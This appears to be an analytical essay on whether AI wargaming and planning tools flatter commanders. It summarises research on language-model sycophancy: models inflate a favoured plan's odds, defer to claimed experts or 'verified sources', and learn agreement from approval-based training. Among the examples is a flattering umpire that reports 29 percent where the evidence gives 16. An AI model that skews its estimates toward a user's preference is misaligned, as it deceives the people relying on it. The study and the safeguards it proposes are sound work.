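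According to Williams, Joyce and their co-writers, earlier versions without the tables, templates and training suffered from "unacceptable Blue bias". They don't say how large it was. Nor is a bias toward blue the same as a bias toward the commander's preferred plan. Suppose an umpire who favors blue gives every step in the bridge example an 85 percent chance of success instead of 80:

Plan A: 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.44, or 44 percent

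Plan B: 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.52, or 52 percent

An error that inflates both plans leaves Plan B ahead. If the umpire raises the estimates only for steps in the plan the commander likes, Plan A gets 44 percent while Plan B stays at 41, and the staff recommends Plan A, the weaker plan. The college designed its safeguards for the first kind of error. Better missile tables might also reduce the second kind, at least for missiles, but the exercise did not test that.

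WarMatrix, the U.S. Air Force's system, leaves more of the umpiring to people. According to the service's release *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability*, more than 150 participants used it for the first time in a two-week wargame that ended on 27 March 2026. It combines existing simulations with AI, and its designers wanted human judgment to stay central to the rulings. The Air Force promises "repeatable adjudication" and a record of decisions and evidence, which would make bias much easier to find than it was at Midway. But the release gives no figures for accuracy or bias, even though the game was supposed to inform the service's top leaders about future forces.

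GenWar, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, uses language models to create scenarios and replay games, according to the Small Wars Journal article, which describes it in a single sentence.

### No published test of deference

None of these papers, releases and articles reports a test of whether a tool defers to the commander. The services may have run one without publishing the results. Their published results cover speed, the share of workable plans, points in a video game, the number of turns completed and the operators' workload.

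A tool could do well on all of these measures and still favor whichever plan the commander likes. The viability ratings from the third Air Force sprint come closest to detecting this, because a rater can stop an unworkable plan by failing it, even if the commander likes it. But Plan A and Plan B could both pass, and the staff needs to know which is more likely to succeed. A tool that reported a 33 percent chance of success as 44 percent would not score any lower on a pass-or-fail rating.

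The Air Force already has much of what it would need to check whether AI planning tools favor a commander's preferred plan. ExecutiveGov describes government-owned software, called an "orchestrator", that runs competing companies' tools in one test environment. Organizers could use it to test every tool with and without a sentence saying that the general prefers the ford.

### Where a preference can enter

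Officers can reveal the commander's preferred plan to a planning tool in many ways, often without meaning to. In the table, "documented" means a public source describes a named tool receiving that kind of input, though no source shows that the input then changed a ruling. "Inferred" means the route is plausible from how such software works, but nobody has described it for a named tool.

| Way in | What it might look like at the bridge | Status |
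|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | "Avoid a frontal assault if you can" | Documented: third DASH sprint |
| Map sketch | The commander draws an arrow across the upstream ford | Documented: COA-GPT, 2026 |
| Feedback rounds | The commander revises Plan A three times and ignores Plan B | Documented: COA-GPT, 2024 |
| Retrieved staff papers | A memo calls Plan A "the general's concept" | Inferred; the staff college agent did draw on stored documents |
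| Conversation history | An officer grumbles about Plan B an hour before asking for its odds | Inferred; COA-GPT did revise plans over several exchanges |
| Criteria weights | Surprise counts double, which suits Plan A | Inferred; the staff college did report weighted scores |
| Later training on user ratings | Officers give high ratings to answers that support the command's plans | Inferred |

A tool that writes plans needs the commander's statement of intent, but an umpire needs it much less when deciding whether boats reach the far bank. A tool that does both jobs could give its umpire only the moves, the forces and the terrain. It is unclear from the public descriptions of these tools whether any of them does this.

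Feedback rounds can also favor a plan by actually improving it. COA-GPT's scores rose after two rounds of requests, and those scores came from the game, which did not take anyone's preferences into account. If a commander spends an afternoon improving a plan for a night crossing and nobody revises the plan for a frontal attack, the night crossing plan may really be better, and the staff would be wrong to call that sycophancy. They would also be wrong to conclude that a night crossing beats a frontal attack, because they have compared a revised plan with a first draft.

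Stored documents are harder to keep track of than the question an officer types. The staff college's agent used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. The college loaded doctrine and reference material, which should not hint at a preferred plan. A brigade might load its own shared folder, including the general's emails and last week's slides. The agent could then base its answer on those files even if the officer's question didn't mention the general.

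Long conversations cause a similar difficulty, because a model can take in only so much text at once. When the staff college's exercise exceeded that limit, the officers wrote a new prompt restating the situation for the agent. Whoever writes such a prompt chooses what to put in it, and could easily include "we are refining Plan A."

Criteria weights can reveal a preference and affect the result directly. The staff college's comparisons gave scores such as 8 out of 10 for tempo and 7 out of 10 for sustainability, but the published account doesn't state who chose the weights or whether the agent had access to them. If a commander doubles the weight on surprise after seeing the plans, even a neutral model will rank Plan A higher. A model with access to the change may also infer the reason for it and give Plan A higher scores on the other criteria.

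Training on user ratings would be the slowest way for a model to develop a bias toward the commander's plan, and the hardest to spot. The Army says it is refining COA-GPT through soldiers' feedback, which may only mean improving its menus. But if developers also trained a model on officers' ratings of its answers, and officers gave higher ratings to answers that agreed with their commander, the model could learn to agree too. It might even learn what the command usually likes, such as attacks from the rear, and favor such plans when the prompt didn't mention the commander.

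## When following the commander is right, and why language models go too far

Staffs need a rule for which parts of a planning tool's answer the commander's words may change. The tool should take the goals, the constraints, the acceptable risk and the weight of each criterion from the commander, but it should estimate the odds of success, the enemy's capability and the expected losses from the evidence.

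At the bridge, the commander may decide that arriving by dawn matters more than saving vehicles. The tool should then rank a faster plan that wrecks more vehicles higher, but it should still predict the same number of wrecked vehicles for that plan. The commander may also choose Plan A, with a 33 percent chance of success, over Plan B, with 41 percent, because fewer people would die if Plan A failed. That is a judgment about which risks are worth taking, and it does not change either percentage.

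| The commander's words | What they should change | What they should leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| "Getting there by dawn matters more than saving vehicles" | The weights on speed and losses | The estimates of speed and losses |
| "I won't accept more than 100 casualties" | Which plans are acceptable | The casualty estimates |
| "Don't shell the town" | The plans, and through them the odds | The strength of the enemy in the town |
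| "I waded the ford last night and it was waist-deep" | The odds of the crossing | The odds of steps that don't depend on the ford |
| "I like Plan A" | How much time the staff spends on Plan A | The odds, the enemy and the losses, unless the commander knows something about them |

The ban on shelling changes the odds honestly, because it changes the plan, just as a commander's improvements to Plan A can.

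In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose a similar rule for chatbots in general. They call an answer sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the answer shifts toward that cue, and the shift damages the answer's "epistemic integrity", meaning its grounding in truth and evidence and its readiness to correct the user. A tool that changes the weight given to speed at the commander's request meets only the first two conditions, while one that raises its estimate of the crossing's odds because the commander likes the crossing meets all three.

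Their second condition also covers answers that never openly agree. A commander might ask, "How do we exploit the surprise we get from the crossing?" If the tool replies with a plan for the pursuit without assessing whether the enemy will be surprised, it has accepted the commander's assumption. Li and colleagues have tried their rule on only 48 examples, and someone still has to judge whether the third condition applies. That judgment is easier in a wargame than in most conversations because a reviewer can check what happened to the odds, the enemy and the losses.

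### When the commander's opinion is evidence

The rule is hardest to apply when the commander knows something that the staff's files don't contain. An officer who has crossed a dozen rivers may be right about this one without being able to explain why. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, argue that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as a piece of evidence, so some movement toward it is reasonable. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new information arrives, gives the size of the movement:

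new odds = old odds × (chance of hearing this opinion if the crossing would succeed ÷ chance of hearing it if the crossing would fail)

An umpire might give the night crossing a 60 percent chance of success, or odds of 1.5 to 1. One commander has studied the ford closely and would favor 80 percent of the crossings that would succeed and 20 percent of those that would fail. Another loves night crossings and would favor 90 percent of them, whether or not they would succeed.

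The commander who studied the ford: 1.5 × (80 ÷ 20) = 6, or 86 percent

The commander who loves night crossings: 1.5 × (90 ÷ 90) = 1.5, or 60 percent

Both commanders might use the same words. Raising the probability that a crossing is good from 60 to 75 percent because the commander favors it would be right if that commander were twice as likely to favor a good crossing as a bad one. Many experienced officers could probably judge ground they had walked that well, though perhaps not the enemy's missile stocks. But an umpire would need the commander's track record to know whether the increase was justified, and a staff is unlikely to have one.

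The umpire can also count the same evidence twice. If the commander prefers the ford because of an intelligence estimate that it is unguarded, and the umpire already has that estimate, the commander's preference adds no evidence.

A staff can avoid most of this difficulty by asking the commander for observations as well as opinions. An umpire can use a report such as "waist-deep, firm gravel, no sentries at two in the morning", and another officer can check it. Once those facts are in the prompt, the commander's liking for the plan should have little further effect. The commander will still have some experience that can't be put into words, and the staff can record its effect openly, for instance as "60 percent on the evidence, 65 on the commander's judgment".

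A commander's confidence might help a plan succeed, since troops may fight harder for a leader who believes in it. That could be a fair reason to raise the estimated odds of holding the bridge, but confidence doesn't change the depth of the river.

### Pressure independence and evidence responsiveness

In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) turn the distinction between pressure and evidence into two formal conditions. In their notation, Q is a question, such as how likely the crossing is to succeed. C is the evidence in the prompt, and C′ is evidence that supports the opposite answer. Pⱼ is social pressure at level j, from 1 (mild) to 3 (strong), and ∅ means no pressure. The expression π(· | …) stands for the probabilities of all the answers the model might give to a prompt.

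**Pressure independence:** π(· | Pⱼ, C, Q) = π(· | ∅, C, Q) for every j above 0

**Evidence responsiveness:** π(· | Pⱼ, C, Q) ≠ π(· | Pⱼ, C′, Q) for every j, including 0

Under the first condition, pressure alone does not change the answers, however strong it is. Under the second, they change when the evidence does, with or without pressure.

An umpire needs both. The table gives three umpires' invented odds for the night crossing. The last two columns assume that the commander's own scouts have just reported enemy guards at the ford.

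| Umpire | Unguarded, no preference stated | Unguarded, commander favors crossing | Guarded, no preference stated | Guarded, commander favors crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80% | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Flattering | 80% | 90% | 40% | 70% |
| Stubborn | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The flattering umpire responds to the guards but also to the commander, so it fails the first condition. Nothing the commander says has any effect on the stubborn umpire, so it passes the first condition and fails the second. In the last column, the correct figure for Plan A is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 16 percent. The flattering umpire would report 29 percent and the stubborn one 33. With these numbers, the stubborn umpire does more damage even though it doesn't flatter the commander.

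In that last column, the pressure conflicts with the evidence. Mohsin and colleagues consider this kind of case the most revealing. If the evidence and the commander both favor the crossing, a sound umpire and a flattering one may give much the same answer.

The first condition requires answers to match exactly, which is too strict for a model whose answers vary anyway, so in practice the researchers allow a small difference. The second requires only that the answers differ, so an umpire that raised the odds after learning of the guards would satisfy it. The researchers also count failing either condition as sycophancy, although few people would call the stubborn umpire a sycophant.

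A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as pressure. Mohsin and colleagues say that a user who explains how a drug moves through the body is supplying evidence, while one who says "As a doctor, you should agree with me" is applying pressure. The distinction is sensible, but a doctor's opinion about a drug does carry some information, as does a brigade commander's opinion about a river. Pressure independence requires that a model not shift its answer toward a bare opinion, even though Bayes' rule would allow some shift. The two standards agree once the commander's knowledge is written out as evidence, which is another reason to ask the commander for observations.

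The researchers also trained small open models to meet both conditions. They wrote 800 sets of questions in mathematics, physics, political science and matters of opinion, each with two opposing bodies of evidence and three levels of pressure from a claimed authority. The training score had separate parts for resisting pressure and following the evidence. Without the part for resisting pressure, the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, drifted about five times as far under pressure but followed the evidence almost as well. Without the main part for following evidence, the model was half as faithful to the evidence, while its resistance to pressure changed much less. The two failures are therefore at least partly separate, and fixing one won't necessarily fix the other. However, the same automated text-comparison program supplied the training rewards and most of the test scores,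 so a check by human readers would be stronger evidence.

How much a model gives way also depends on the form the pressure takes. Before this training, Llama 3.1 8B kept its position on opinion questions 94 percent of the time under mild pressure and 89 percent under strong pressure. In a separate test where the prompt suggested a wrong answer, the same model was sycophantic 72 percent of the time before training and 55 percent after.

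### Why training on human approval rewards agreement

The pressure on a language model to please people can come from its later training, not from learning to predict text. In that later training, developers commonly show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They train a second program, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and adjust the language model so that its answers score well. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement higher, and the language model learns to agree.

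Mohsin and colleagues cite earlier research that found this tendency in human ratings. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) summarizes research in which both people and reward models gave higher ratings to answers that affirmed the user. This could happen even if none of the raters wanted flattery. Someone who already thinks a night crossing is a good idea will probably find the case for it better argued, and very few raters could check its odds of success.

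Even a modest preference for agreement can have a large effect. In the standard mathematical account, which Mohsin and colleagues use, ideal training makes the probability of each answer proportional to

old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

where β is a number that controls how strongly the training holds the model to its old behavior. Say a model originally agrees with the user 25 percent of the time and disagrees 75 percent, and agreeing earns a reward higher by exactly β. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by e, about 2.7:

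Before: 25 to 75, or 25 percent

After: 68 to 75, or 48 percent

The model now agrees nearly twice as often on the same evidence. The reward is a single number, so it can't show whether an answer scored well for being accurate or for being agreeable.

Comparisons of models before and after this kind of training fit the account. Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, gave models multiple-choice questions and told them that two invented experts endorsed a wrong answer. The base version of Llama 3.0 8B chose the experts' answer 61 percent of the time, and the version trained to follow instructions chose it 96 percent of the time. The gap was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, at 81 and 90 percent. But instruction training also teaches a model to use whatever is in its prompt, so human approval may not explain the whole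 difference.

Training a model to be pleasant may have a similar side effect. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher studied this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026). According to *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026), they found that warmer models were more likely to affirm users' mistaken beliefs. A headquarters that asked its supplier for a friendlier planning assistant could therefore get a less reliable umpire, even if nobody had changed the part of the software that handles rulings.

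Shapira and colleagues doubt that approval-seeking explains most of this behavior. They told models in one condition that the user would see the answer, and in another that only an independent grader would. A user's false claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both. This is evidence against the idea that models flatter only when the user will see the answer, but it is weaker evidence against the training explanation, because a habit learned from approval during training could persist when the user won't see the answer. The researchers also told the models in both conditions that only factual correctness would count toward the score, which may have reduced any effect of who would see the answer.

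### How far an opinion moves the odds

None of the experiments described here used commanders, military staffs or war plans. The opinions came from anonymous users, people with common first names, invented professors and unnamed "verified sources". A general's rank might have a stronger effect than any of these. Most of the questions also had a known right answer, which a contested river crossing doesn't have. Nobody has measured whether a model is easier to sway on military questions because it has no firm answer to begin with, or whether it is more cautious about war than about trivia.

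BASIL comes closest to the problem of the commander's favored plan, because Atwell and colleagues measured changes in probabilities. They asked models how an unfinished conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether people in a given country would find an action acceptable. For each case they compared three conditions:

- **No opinion:** the model receives the case and the evidence, and gives a probability.
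- **A third party's opinion:** the prompt adds that someone with a common first name believes the outcome will occur.
- **The user's opinion:** the prompt replaces that person with "I".

The step from no opinion to the third party's shows how much the model moves when anybody expresses a view. The further step to the user's opinion shows how much it moves because the view belongs to the person asking. Atwell and colleagues measure each step as a change in log-odds:

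change = log(p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂)) − log(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁))

Here p₁ is the probability before the step and p₂ the probability after it. With natural logarithms, a rise from 60 to 75 percent is a change of 0.69. A rise from 90 to 95 percent is slightly larger, at 0.75, because it halves the chance of failure.

The table gives the published results for the six models that had no special training against sycophancy. The last column applies each total to the crossing to show the size of the effect, but the researchers didn't test that case.

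| Model | Third party's opinion | Further effect of the user's opinion | Total | A 60 percent estimate would become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 83 percent |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 72 percent |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 74 percent |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 67 percent |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 69 percent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 64 percent |

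The two steps don't always add up exactly to the total. All six models moved further for the user than for a third party, and each difference was statistically significant. The two small Llama models hardly moved for the third party but moved a long way for the user. GPT-4o mini made most of its movement as soon as anyone expressed an opinion, so it might respond to a captain's view of Plan A almost as readily as to the general's.

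Even the smallest total in the table could matter in a close comparison. A change of 0.15 would raise Plan A from 33 to about 36 percent, roughly half the increase it needs to tie with Plan B. A change of 0.40, like GPT-4o mini's, would raise it to 42 percent, slightly ahead of Plan B. Most of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to what a current umpire would do.

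Confident wording had a larger effect than tentative wording, and commanders seldom present their plans tentatively. In a small follow-up with Llama 3.2 3B, "I'm pretty sure" produced a total change of 1.11, compared with 0.48 for "I think".

BASIL's comparison has limits when the user is a general. The first step can already contain some flattery, because a model may infer that the user shares the third party's view. The view of a general who has seen the river also deserves more weight than that of a stranger called James, so part of the second step could be justified. A fairer comparison would use another officer who had seen the same river.

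Atwell and colleagues also checked whether the user's opinion made the models' reasoning worse. They asked each model how likely the outcome was before it considered the evidence, and how likely the evidence would be if the outcome did or didn't occur. From these answers, they used Bayes' rule to calculate what the model's final answer should have been. A push toward the user's view usually increased the error if the model had already overreacted to the evidence, and reduced it if the model had underreacted. GPT-4o mini's typical error rose by about 10 percentage points in the first case and fell by about 10 in the second.

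A biased umpire can reach the right estimate by accident. If it gave too little weight to a report that the ford was unguarded, the general's enthusiasm might raise its estimate to the correct figure. A staff that checked only the accuracy of the umpire's rulings would miss the bias until the general favored a plan that the umpire already overrated.

### Where the opinion sits and who seems to hold it

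Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a claim's position in the prompt affects how often models agree with it. They gave five models of about eight billion parameters each (Qwen3 and four versions of Llama 3) 285 multiple-choice questions, pairing each question with each of its three wrong answers. Each prompt included a short biography of an invented professor and a fixed sentence declaring the wrong answer correct. Placing the claim later in the prompt, with the wording unchanged, raised the share of answers that matched it in all five models, by 2.6 to 9.9 percentage points.

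Some of the matches were probably chance, because a model that doesn't know an answer will sometimes pick the professor's. But the questions were the same in both layouts, so chance doesn't explain the difference. A planning tool often receives the officer's latest remark at the end of a long prompt, after the maps and the intelligence reports. If larger models behave the same way, a passing comment about the general's preference could have more effect at the end of the prompt than in the mission statement at the top.

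The researchers also estimated which words most influenced each answer. In four of the five models, the professor's flat statement of the answer had more influence relative to the professor's credentials when the model gave in than when it resisted. Deleting the general's name from a prompt may therefore do little good if "Plan A will work" stays in.

A claim can be even more persuasive when it seems to come from a reliable source. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested three commercial models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20) and five open ones (Gemma 4, GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and two versions of OLMo). They took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly and added a note that began "According to the verified source" and gave a wrong answer. The note overturned between 45 and 88 percent of the correct answers in every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro.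 In most of the models, a user who claimed to be an expert and was "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer had less effect.

Kumar and Chopra then identified patterns of activity in some of the open models that went with each kind of claim, and removed them one at a time. In Qwen3.5, removing the pattern for sources cut agreement with wrong sources by 70 percentage points, but agreement with wrong users by only 17. Removing the pattern for users cut agreement with wrong users by 42 points and with wrong sources by 11. GPT-OSS and OLMo-3.1 also showed a difference, but it was less clear. The researchers conclude that a model trained not to defer to users could still defer to a misleading source.

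This matters for planning because a commander's opinion can reach the tool looking as if it came from another source. Suppose a general says one morning that the enemy never guards the upstream ford. A staff officer puts it in a briefing, another copies it into the intelligence estimate, and by evening the tool retrieves it as an official finding. A model that would have resisted "the general thinks the ford is unguarded" might accept "the approved estimate assesses that the ford is unguarded". Without anyone having lied, the general may then take the tool's answer as confirmation.

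### Receptiveness and the cost of resisting

Some researchers think tests for sycophancy can wrongly count good manners as sycophancy. Isley and colleagues distinguish deference, in which the model's judgment moves toward the user's, from receptiveness, in which the model shows that it has understood the user's view and may still disagree. They took human replies to people seeking moral advice on Reddit and had a model rewrite them to be more receptive. The rewrites kept the original verdict 98 percent of the time but scored substantially higher on common measures of "social sycophancy." In an experiment with 200 people, participants preferred the receptive versions even when they thought the advice-seeker was in the wrong.

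A planning tool's answer can praise the commander's plan without favoring it. For example, it might begin "Plan A makes clever use of the ford" and then give the plan a 33 percent chance of success. Such an answer may even be more useful than a blunt one, because a commander who feels insulted may stop reading. Reviewers should therefore check the odds for bias and not count compliments as evidence of it.

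Isley and colleagues measured deference itself by presenting each dispute twice, once as the advice-seeker's own story and once as a neutral account about somebody else. A score of 0.5 means the model was equally kind to the advice-seeker in both versions. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash all scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56, which means the personal version got the kinder verdict more often than the neutral one did, by 12 cases in every 100.

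Telling models to be more receptive made their scores worse. Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 0.47 to 0.56, and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the researchers instead had each model reach its judgment first and then rephrase the answer, the scores barely changed, at 0.48 and 0.50, and the answers still became much more receptive. A planning tool could likewise set the odds before writing a tactful summary for the commander. That would keep the tone from affecting the odds, but it wouldn't help if the prompt already included the commander's preference when the model set them.

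A good score on moral advice does not guarantee a good score elsewhere. Shapira and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 5 on factual questions where the user asserted an answer that conflicted with the model's own, and it switched to the user's answer 78 percent of the time. Telling a story from one's own side is a much weaker cue than asserting an answer, so a staff that tested its umpire with only one of these cues could easily misjudge how it responds to the other.

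Shapira and colleagues also dispute the usual account of sycophancy. They see factual sycophancy as an excess of a useful behavior they call in-context updating, which means changing an answer in response to information in the prompt. Their main experiments used GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models followed a user's false claim more often than a neutral third party's, as in BASIL, but followed apparently reliable sources far more often than either. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a reliable source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their minds usually sided with the source. These results suggest that a model might well give a scouting report more weight than the commander's enthusiasm for a plan, provided the prompt labels both accurately.

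When developers try to reduce excessive deference to the user, models can also become less likely to follow reliable sources. Claude Opus 5 switched to the user's answer only 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Sonnet 5, but it also switched to the answer of a source described as trustworthy only 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet 5. In half of these questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct, so Opus 5 was rejecting correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. Instructions that warned models only about deferring to the user also made them follow reliable sources less.

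The same link appeared inside two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Shapira and colleagues identified 1,000 of each model's billions of internal numbers that supported sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well on reading, coding and general knowledge, but they also accepted fewer correct answers from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of deference to reliable sources, about a third of the numbers they found were the same.

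That overlap is compatible with the separate patterns that Kumar and Chopra found for users and sources, because those patterns were very similar overall and differed only in a small part. The two results could both come from a shared mechanism for accepting claims, with some additional processing that depends on who makes them. The experiments used different models and methods, and neither shows how much is shared in the models that a headquarters would buy.

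An instruction meant to stop the umpire from flattering the commander, such as "do not be swayed by the commander," might also make it slower to accept the commander's report that tanks have arrived at the ford. The staff can reduce this risk by giving the umpire the report without saying which plan the commander prefers.

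## How the comparison of options can be tilted

A comparison can favor the commander's plan even if every ruling in the wargame is fair, because bias can also enter when somebody writes the alternatives, chooses the criteria and turns the results into scores. A language model can now do all of this, and a planner in a hurry can ask it to compare two plans without running a wargame.

There is little public evidence of how well such tools compare plans. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System for Military*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose a system that would cover planning from mission analysis to the final choice. They say that public evaluations of complete systems are scarce because of security rules and commercial restrictions.

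### Weak alternatives

Staffs were writing weak alternatives long before they had language models. Brender (2025), in *Risk-Decision Methodology*, complains of staffs "habituated to producing a directed COA (with two throwaways)". A directed course of action (COA) is one that the commander has told the staff to write, and the throwaways make up the usual three. A staff that already knows which plan the commander will choose has little reason to work on the others. Brender, a retired Army major who taught the planning process, does not say how often this happens.

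At the bridge, even modest extra work on Plan A alone could change the result. Suppose it raises the chance of success of every step in Plan A from 80 to 84 percent:

Plan A, revised: 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 = 0.42, or 42 percent

Plan B, first draft: 41 percent, as before

Plan B, with the same improvement: 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 = 0.50, or 50 percent

Plan A's 42 percent is an honest estimate, and the staff would still be recommending the weaker idea.

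Doctrine offers some protection by requiring every plan to be feasible and distinguishable. A frontal attack without enough shells to silence the guns is not feasible, so the staff must fix or drop it. Three night crossings that differ only in their start times are not distinguishable. But both tests are pass/fail, and Plan B passes them in its first draft because the brigade has the means to attempt it and it clearly differs from a crossing upstream. The staff can most easily make an alternative distinguishable by writing one that nobody would choose.

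Brender uses a stricter standard, under which a plan is suitable only once it makes the friendly side more likely to win than to lose. By that standard, neither plan for the bridge is ready, and the staff should keep working on both.

A language model could create the same imbalance in seconds. After an hour of discussing Plan A with an officer, it has many details about the ford and almost none about the frontal attack. If the officer then asks for two alternatives, it may fill the gaps with generic text. This can be harder to notice than neglect by a human staff, which often shows up as four lines on a slide, because a model can write all three plans with equal length and polish.

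The obvious remedy is to give each plan the same number of revisions, the same specialists and, if a model is helping, its own fresh session. However, equal effort does not guarantee different plans. The U.S. Army's *Developing multiple sustainment courses of action in support of a maneuver plan*, an article about logistics planning, reports that even units that deliberately set up two or more teams often get the same plan from each, or plans too similar to force an important decision. Two sessions with the same model could easily produce similar plans too, since both draw on the same training.

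Brender's method helps here. Before writing any plan, the staff lists the obstacles to the mission and thinks of several general ways to counter each one. For example, artillery could suppress the guns on the far bank, smoke could blind them, or the brigade could cross beyond their range. Each plan then starts from a different counter. If planners can think of only one counter, they know before writing that they have only one plan.

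Developing three plans with equal effort also takes time, and two of them will be rejected. Brender answers that the rejected plans remain useful as "branch plans", which the unit can switch to if the situation changes, and as deception plans, which the enemy may well believe because they could have worked. That is a good argument for developing serious alternatives, but a brigade with two hours to plan may have time to develop only one plan. The commander can then direct a single plan, and the staff can test it thoroughly and report its odds without comparing it with plans that nobody developed.

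### Criteria and weights

The commander has a proper role in choosing how to compare the plans. According to Marine Corps University's *5-13 Pos Eval Criteria*, a short training piece, a plan must meet two sets of criteria. The first is a fixed set of tests that includes feasibility and distinguishability. The commander directs the second, and may choose from a long list that includes speed, casualties, "opportunity for maneuver", and ease of supply.

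Suppose the staff at the bridge scores each plan from 1 to 5 on three criteria. A higher score is always better, so a high score for losses means few losses.

| Criterion | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Losses | 0.3 | 2 | 4 |
| Supply | 0.2 | 3 | 3 |

The staff multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results:

Plan A: (0.5 × 4) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.2 × 3) = 3.2

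Plan B: (0.5 × 3) + (0.3 × 4) + (0.2 × 3) = 3.3

Plan B leads narrowly. If the tool raises Plan A's score for losses from 2 to 3, Plan A's total becomes 3.5 and it wins. If the commander instead announces that speed matters more and changes the weights to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the scores for each criterion don't change, and Plan A wins by 3.4 to 3.2.

Plan A wins both times, but only the commander's change is legitimate, because it is the commander's job to decide what matters, while predictions of what is likely to happen should rest on evidence. Any officer can see the new weights and argue with them. The tool's change amounts to a prediction that fewer soldiers will die. If nothing new supports that prediction, the commander will approve Plan A with a false idea of how many soldiers are likely to die.

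Even an open change to the weights can mislead if it is made after the totals are known. With supply fixed at 0.2, Plan A leads once the weight on speed passes 0.53, so a very small adjustment is enough. A commander who sees Plan B ahead and raises the weight on speed until Plan A wins is entitled to make that decision. But the matrix then only records the decision, and the staff shouldn't present it as independent support.

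The choice of criteria can tilt the comparison just as the weights can. Marine Corps University's list contains both "speed" and "operation timing", which would reward much the same thing at the bridge. If the three original criteria have equal weight, Plan B leads by an average of 3.3 to 3.0. If timing is added as a fourth, with Plan A scoring 4 and Plan B 3 for the same reasons as before, both plans average 3.25, even though none of the original scores has changed. A model that knows which plan the commander favors might suggest such a criterion, and the suggestion would look sensible.

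The remedy for this is to fix the criteria and their weights before anyone sees the plans. Brender's method makes this fairly easy, because he takes the criteria from the two to four most serious risks the staff identified at the start. At least one must be a risk to the mission, such as arriving late, and at least one a risk to the force, such as casualties. Risks to the mission always get more weight, but the planner decides how much more. In the bridge case, weights of 0.5 and 0.6 on speed both follow his rule but produce different winners.

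Fixing the criteria early also fails to prevent bias if the commander already has a night crossing in mind and chooses criteria that suit it. A complete ban on later changes would be foolish, because the staff may discover during the wargame that rain would make the ford impassable to the relief force, and it needs to take that into account even if nobody listed it. The staff can add the criterion, record who asked for it and why, and show the totals with and without it.

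Honest staffs can also get the arithmetic wrong. Some matrices rank the plans on each criterion, with 1 as the best, so the lowest total wins. Suppose speed counts double, Plan A ranks first on speed, and Plan B ranks first on losses. Plan A then totals 4 and Plan B totals 5, so Plan A wins, but anyone who assumes the highest total wins will pick Plan B. In April 2016 the U.S. Army corrected errors in how its manual *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) told staffs to weight criteria. *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) has since replaced the manual's planning chapters, but an AI tool that searches a brigade's shared folders could still find the old edition. The staff should write on the matrix whether the lowest or highest total wins, and check one total by hand.

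### Scores

Plan B leads by only 0.1, so raising any one of Plan A's scores by a point, or lowering any one of Plan B's by a point, puts Plan A ahead. A tool can usually support a single change with a plausible reason, such as the benefits of surprise.

A sensitivity check shows how much the result depends on such judgments. Suppose each of the six scores is equally likely to be one point too high, right, or one point too low. Across all 729 combinations, Plan B wins 53 percent, Plan A wins 42 percent, and the rest are ties. An honest staff would tell the commander that the matrix can't reliably show which plan is better, and the commander could then choose Plan A without anyone improving its scores.

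But the check can't detect a tool that inflates every score for one plan. If the tool adds a point to all three of Plan A's scores, Plan A leads by 4.2 to 3.3, and no single one-point change will reverse that lead. The check would therefore make a heavily biased comparison look more reliable than a slightly biased one.

A better defense against that kind of bias is to tie each score to something the staff can count. Brender wants planners to compare plans by measured amounts, such as sixty minutes of protection from enemy fire versus thirty. At the bridge, a score of 2 for losses might mean 100 to 150 casualties and a score of 3 might mean 50 to 99. The tool then can't raise the score without lowering its casualty estimate, and the brigade's medical officer can ask why the estimate fell.

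Brender leaves enemy resolve and public sentiment out of his method because they are hard to count, though he accepts that they are real. But the defenders' resolve could decide whether they run when a battalion appears behind them. A staff that scores only what it can count may get a cleaner comparison but leave out the more important factors.

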